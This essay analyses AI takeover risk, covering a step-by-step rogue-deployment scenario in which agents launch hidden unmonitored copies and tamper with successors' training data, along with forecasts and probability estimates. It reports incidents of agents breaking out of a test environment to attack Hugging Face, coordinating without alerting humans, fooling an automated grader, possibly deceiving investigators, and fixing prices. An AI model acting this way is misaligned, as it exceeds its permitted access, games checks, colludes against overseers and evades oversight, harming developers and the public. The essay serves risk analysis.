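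What she expects by about February 2027 is narrower: agents that are probably capable of setting up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on the company's computers without anybody there knowing. She describes how this could lead to a takeover in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*:

1. Agents get the access of an ordinary employee and start new agents with monitoring switched off.
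2. The hidden group grows to somewhere between 100 and 10,000 agents, using too little of the company's computing power to stand out.
3. Whenever the company finishes a new model, the group recruits it, or tampers with its training data to make it loyal.
4. The company hands more and more of its research to AI systems, so the group gradually gains control over how it develops future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which lets the group seize power by force.

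On this route, nothing has to leave the company until late. The group already has the best models and enormous amounts of computing power, so it doesn't need to rent chips or earn money. Cotra therefore worries much less about openly released models, which would be outside the company with few resources and weaker abilities. The group also avoids most of the obstacles a rogue agent would meet in the outside world, though it still has to get past the developer's own monitoring.

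The agents Cotra investigated couldn't have done this. Each had a fixed budget and, as far as she could tell, no way to start more agents. They also paid almost no attention to humans. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* mentions that some agents later gained administrator access at OpenAI, but Cotra notes that they were then so conspicuous that the security team quickly shut them down.

She suspects that this indifference to humans was an accident of the task. The agents expected an automated grader, so they tried to fool it. She thinks they would probably have tried to fool people if they had expected people to check their work. This is plausible, but nobody can test it on the main model because OpenAI has closed off access to it.

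The scenario depends most on the third step. A hidden group that couldn't influence new models would soon be out of date, and the company could use better models to search for it. There is no known case of agents secretly making their successors loyal to them. A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested a small part of the idea. The researchers added about 250 doctored documents to the training data of several models, which made the models produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular phrase. But the researchers controlled the data, and producing gibberish on cue is much simpler than being loyal to a group of agents.

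Cotra thinks a company could miss all this because AI agents already make so many mistakes. If an agent lied to investigators to protect the group, they would probably take it for ordinary carelessness. Her own team had a similar problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the attack. But careless agents would also struggle to keep a secret for months, and thousands of them would have to keep this one. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice.

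### Where the 100,000 rogue agents are

The date of the replication timeline's first forecast has passed. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported anything close to 100,000 rogue agents, or even one confirmed agent that was spreading freely. Anthropic had seen no fully uncontrolled replicator by October. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending June 12* (2026) records an AI worm that copied itself over several generations, but only in a contained experiment led by the University of Toronto. The tracker is a weak source because an AI model writes its posts. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board don't count toward the forecast, because they ran on OpenAI's hardware and stopped when their runs ended.

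But an agent that nobody has observed may still exist. Suppose each rogue agent has a 0.1 percent chance of being publicly identified, independently of the others. The chance that all N agents stay hidden is:

0.999ᴺ

If each agent independently had a 0.1 percent chance of being reported, the chance of no reports would be about 90 percent with 100 agents, 37 percent with 1,000, and practically zero with 100,000. The 0.1 percent is invented, but the pattern holds for other small probabilities. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against a huge population, but it barely changes the odds that a small one exists.

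This reasoning is weaker if the agents share a disguise, because they could then all stay hidden together. The timeline also defines "rogue" broadly. Nobody can control its agents any more, but most still follow the instructions of whoever launched them and send that person money. To a bank or a victim, such an agent would look like a bot that a criminal still runs, and it might never be recorded as anything else. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, METR judged in a 2024 analysis that authorities would struggle to find hidden computing clusters run by agents with expert security skills.

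Hiding the effects would be harder. In the timeline, the public panics briefly by November 2026, governments set up teams to hunt the agents, and about 3,000 destructive agents attack power grids, ports and water plants. None of this has come to light, so the forecast was almost certainly far too high for its date. Its assumption about ability was closer to the truth, since an openly released model completed the whole copying process in simplified tests this year. The timeline seems to overestimate how quickly people would release such agents, how well the agents would survive, or both.

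### What has happened and what remains conjecture

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a technical boundary | Has happened | Agents left OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face |
| Cooperating secretly on a developer's machines | Has happened, for days at a time | The message boards, and the later break-in to a research cluster |
| Copying a model to new machines | Only in tests | Openly released models, with easy targets |
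| Living on its own income | Not shown, even in tests with real customers | Most agent-run businesses lost money |
| Managing a business and its staff | Has happened, with human sponsors | The San Francisco shop |
| Getting people to act on its behalf | Has happened, with no sign of a plan | The campaign to keep GPT-4o |
| Passing its goals on to the next model | Conjecture | Tests cover only a small part |
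| Surviving for months while people search for it | Conjecture | None |
| Commanding armed forces or essential services against people's will | Conjecture | None |
| Making that power permanent | Conjecture | None |

The steps that have happened involved different systems in very different circumstances, and no single system has linked several of them. For example, GPT-4o had devoted followers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were different systems and had none. The boundaries between some steps are also blurred. According to Hugging Face's report, quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the agents left self-restarting programs on 11 machines, and the company had to rebuild one of its main clusters. This is a limited form of persistence, though the programs were tools and not copies of the agents.

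### How to combine the probabilities

A takeover needs several things to go right for the AI, which makes it less likely. People who argue about the overall risk often disagree about whether this outweighs the added risk from the several ways a takeover could happen.

Five independent steps with a 50 percent chance each all succeed only about 3 percent of the time, as in the chain described at the start. But if there are three independent routes to a takeover and each has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent:

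1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

Both results change if the same underlying fact affects every step or route. For example, suppose future AI systems are equally likely to be very capable, succeeding at each step 90 percent of the time, or less capable, succeeding 10 percent of the time. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of completing all five is now about 30 percent, because a system that gets through the first step is probably very capable.

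A shared cause makes a long chain of steps more likely to succeed, but it lowers the chance that at least one of several separate routes works. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that developers fail to make AI systems safe. If they fail, each of three routes has an independent 50 percent chance of working, and if they succeed, none of the routes works. Each route then has a 10 percent chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 17.5 percent. If the routes were unrelated, it would be 27 percent. Treating a long list of dangers as unrelated can therefore make the total risk look higher than it is.

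Carlsmith's is the best-known attempt to estimate this risk carefully. He split it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that can plan and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
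| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The result is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates, and few people could say with confidence whether the right number for such a claim is 40 or 50 percent. If every estimate were ten percentage points lower, the total would be 1.6 percent. If each were ten points higher, with the last one capped at 100 percent, it would be almost 13 percent.

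His reviewers disagreed much more widely than that. Soares put the total at 77 percent or more, Tarsney at 3.5 percent, and Thorstad at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Soares objected partly to the method. He thinks splitting a risk into many stages makes the estimate too low, because people give each stage a moderate number without fully taking in what the earlier stages imply. For example, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, they are clearly capable and poorly controlled, so they are more likely to take power than they seem today.

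Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, so the objection is that he didn't adjust them enough. His fifth claim, the step from enormous damage to permanent control, may be the hardest to judge, because no AI system has come near it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* considers a similar disagreement. A sceptic can list enough slow or uncertain steps to push the danger a century into the future. The review replies that it is hard to make the numbers work without leaving at least a 5 to 10 percent chance of disaster in the next decade. A lower figure is easy to calculate, since six steps at 40 percent each give only 0.4 percent, but a formula can't show whether anyone can defend such low numbers for every step.

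### Current forecasts and what they count

Forecasts of AI disaster are hard to compare because people use different definitions. Those below range from Yudkowsky's to those of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, who took part in a 2022 tournament alongside AI experts. The forecasts also include a late 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

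| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as reported by Kraus | 99.5% | A particular journalist dies because of AI |
| MIRI, as estimated by Astral Codex Ten | About 95 to 99% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "High risk" | AI takes over within three years |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takes over at some point |
| Author of the Astral Codex Ten review | Under 25% | "Doom", without an exact definition |
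| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 0.38% (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. A takeover doesn't have to kill anyone, so a person could consistently believe that takeover is likely and extinction is not. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, but the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. The larger number also covers disasters that people cause with AI's help.

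His latest forecast, given at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, does not include a probability. "High risk" could mean 15 percent to one listener and 60 percent to another. But the three-year limit makes the forecast easier to check than those for 2070 or 2100, at least if he turns out to be right. If there is no takeover by the end of 2029, that alone won't show that the risk was low.

The low figures deserve some weight, because superforecasters are good at resisting dramatic stories. But they have a poor record on AI. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters may not be as wrong about what AI will do as they were about how fast it would improve, but expecting slow progress gave them less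 reason to expect a disaster.

Some sceptics refuse to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events or tested theories to base them on. The size of the disagreement supports their argument, since Soares's figure is almost four million times Thorstad's. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any decision implies some view of the risk. Often the most useful part of a forecast is the author's explanation of which step they find hard to believe.

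### From wealth to lasting control

Money alone doesn't give anyone lasting control, because it works only while other people honour it. In October 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in the country, and it later broke up his oil company. The state controlled the police, the courts and the prisons, so his billions of dollars didn't protect him.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI version of this problem. One feared that a trading program might collect trillions of dollars and use them to gain other kinds of power. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets rather than tolerate that much dominance. A third worried more about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would know how to operate in the physical world.

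To keep power against people's will, an AI system would need some way to stop them from unplugging it. It could do this by force, which today means either robots and drones or soldiers who follow its orders. Cotra expects that countries will eventually build drone armies and use AI commanders because they will need them to keep up with one another, though no country has yet given AI that much control. An AI that controlled the software could then take over an existing army instead of building its own.

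The AI system would also have to keep its own machines running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded around 220 faults in the chips or their memory in 54 days. Even if faults had continued at that rate, and each had destroyed a chip that nobody replaced, half the chips would still have been working after seven years. The power supply would be a more urgent problem, because power stations and grids need constant attention from people. Replacement chips would have to come from factories that need thousands of suppliers.

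An AI that removed people too early would therefore destroy itself. For this reason, the pandemic in the Sable story leaves enough people alive to keep things running while robots replace the dead. This dependence on people is one of the strongest objections to scenarios of a sudden takeover in the near future, since robots can't yet do most of this work. The objection is weaker against a gradual takeover, in which people keep the power stations running because they need the AI or don't know who they are working for.

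People's dependence on an AI system can protect it without any use of force. If a country's hospitals, banks and army all run on one model, switching it off might kill more people than leaving it on. But people can reduce their dependence if they have a few years, so dependence alone gives the system time but not permanent control. Dependence becomes far more dangerous if the system can use that time to prevent people from building an alternative.

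If an AI system gained working infrastructure, the means to use force and people's dependence on it, its power could last longer than any dictator's. Dictators grow old and need soldiers who are willing to obey, whereas an AI system could keep copies of itself indefinitely and wouldn't need human soldiers. Bostrom adds that once a system had no intelligent opponents, it could take its time and acquire whatever it still lacked, as long as its abilities were above a fairly low threshold.

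Critics mostly doubt that an AI system would gain lasting control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether much greater intelligence always brings much greater power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the one between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

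Kraus argues that Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and that people could have stopped it at each one, for example with better security at the company or at biological laboratories. Even a superintelligence might need a long time to invent new weapons, since experiments take time.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a comparison to chess. Someone playing against Stockfish, a leading chess program, can't predict which moves it will make but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of their story as a prediction, so showing that one of Sable's tricks wouldn't work doesn't refute that prediction.

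The comparison is useful but limited, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had to start without its queen and both rooks, a good club player could beat it. In a real struggle for control, people would start with the armies, the power stations and nearly all the money. The disagreement is therefore about how large a head start greater intelligence can overcome. Experience with today's systems provides little evidence about this, because none of them is much more intelligent than people in every respect.

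The other main objection is that an AI system would face other AI systems as well as people. Kraus expects there could be billions of capable agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and many of them might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to side with one another against humans instead.

There is some evidence for both views. On OpenAI's message board, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack and none alerted a human, but nearly all were copies of one model with similar tasks. In the vending-machine simulation, competing models from three developers agreed to fix prices and then repeatedly cheated one another. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggests that an independently trained model might be more likely to report a conspiracy, and sees this as an argument for having many kinds of models. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's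 computing power from 2028. If he is right, there may be billions of agents but only two or three kinds of model among the most capable ones.
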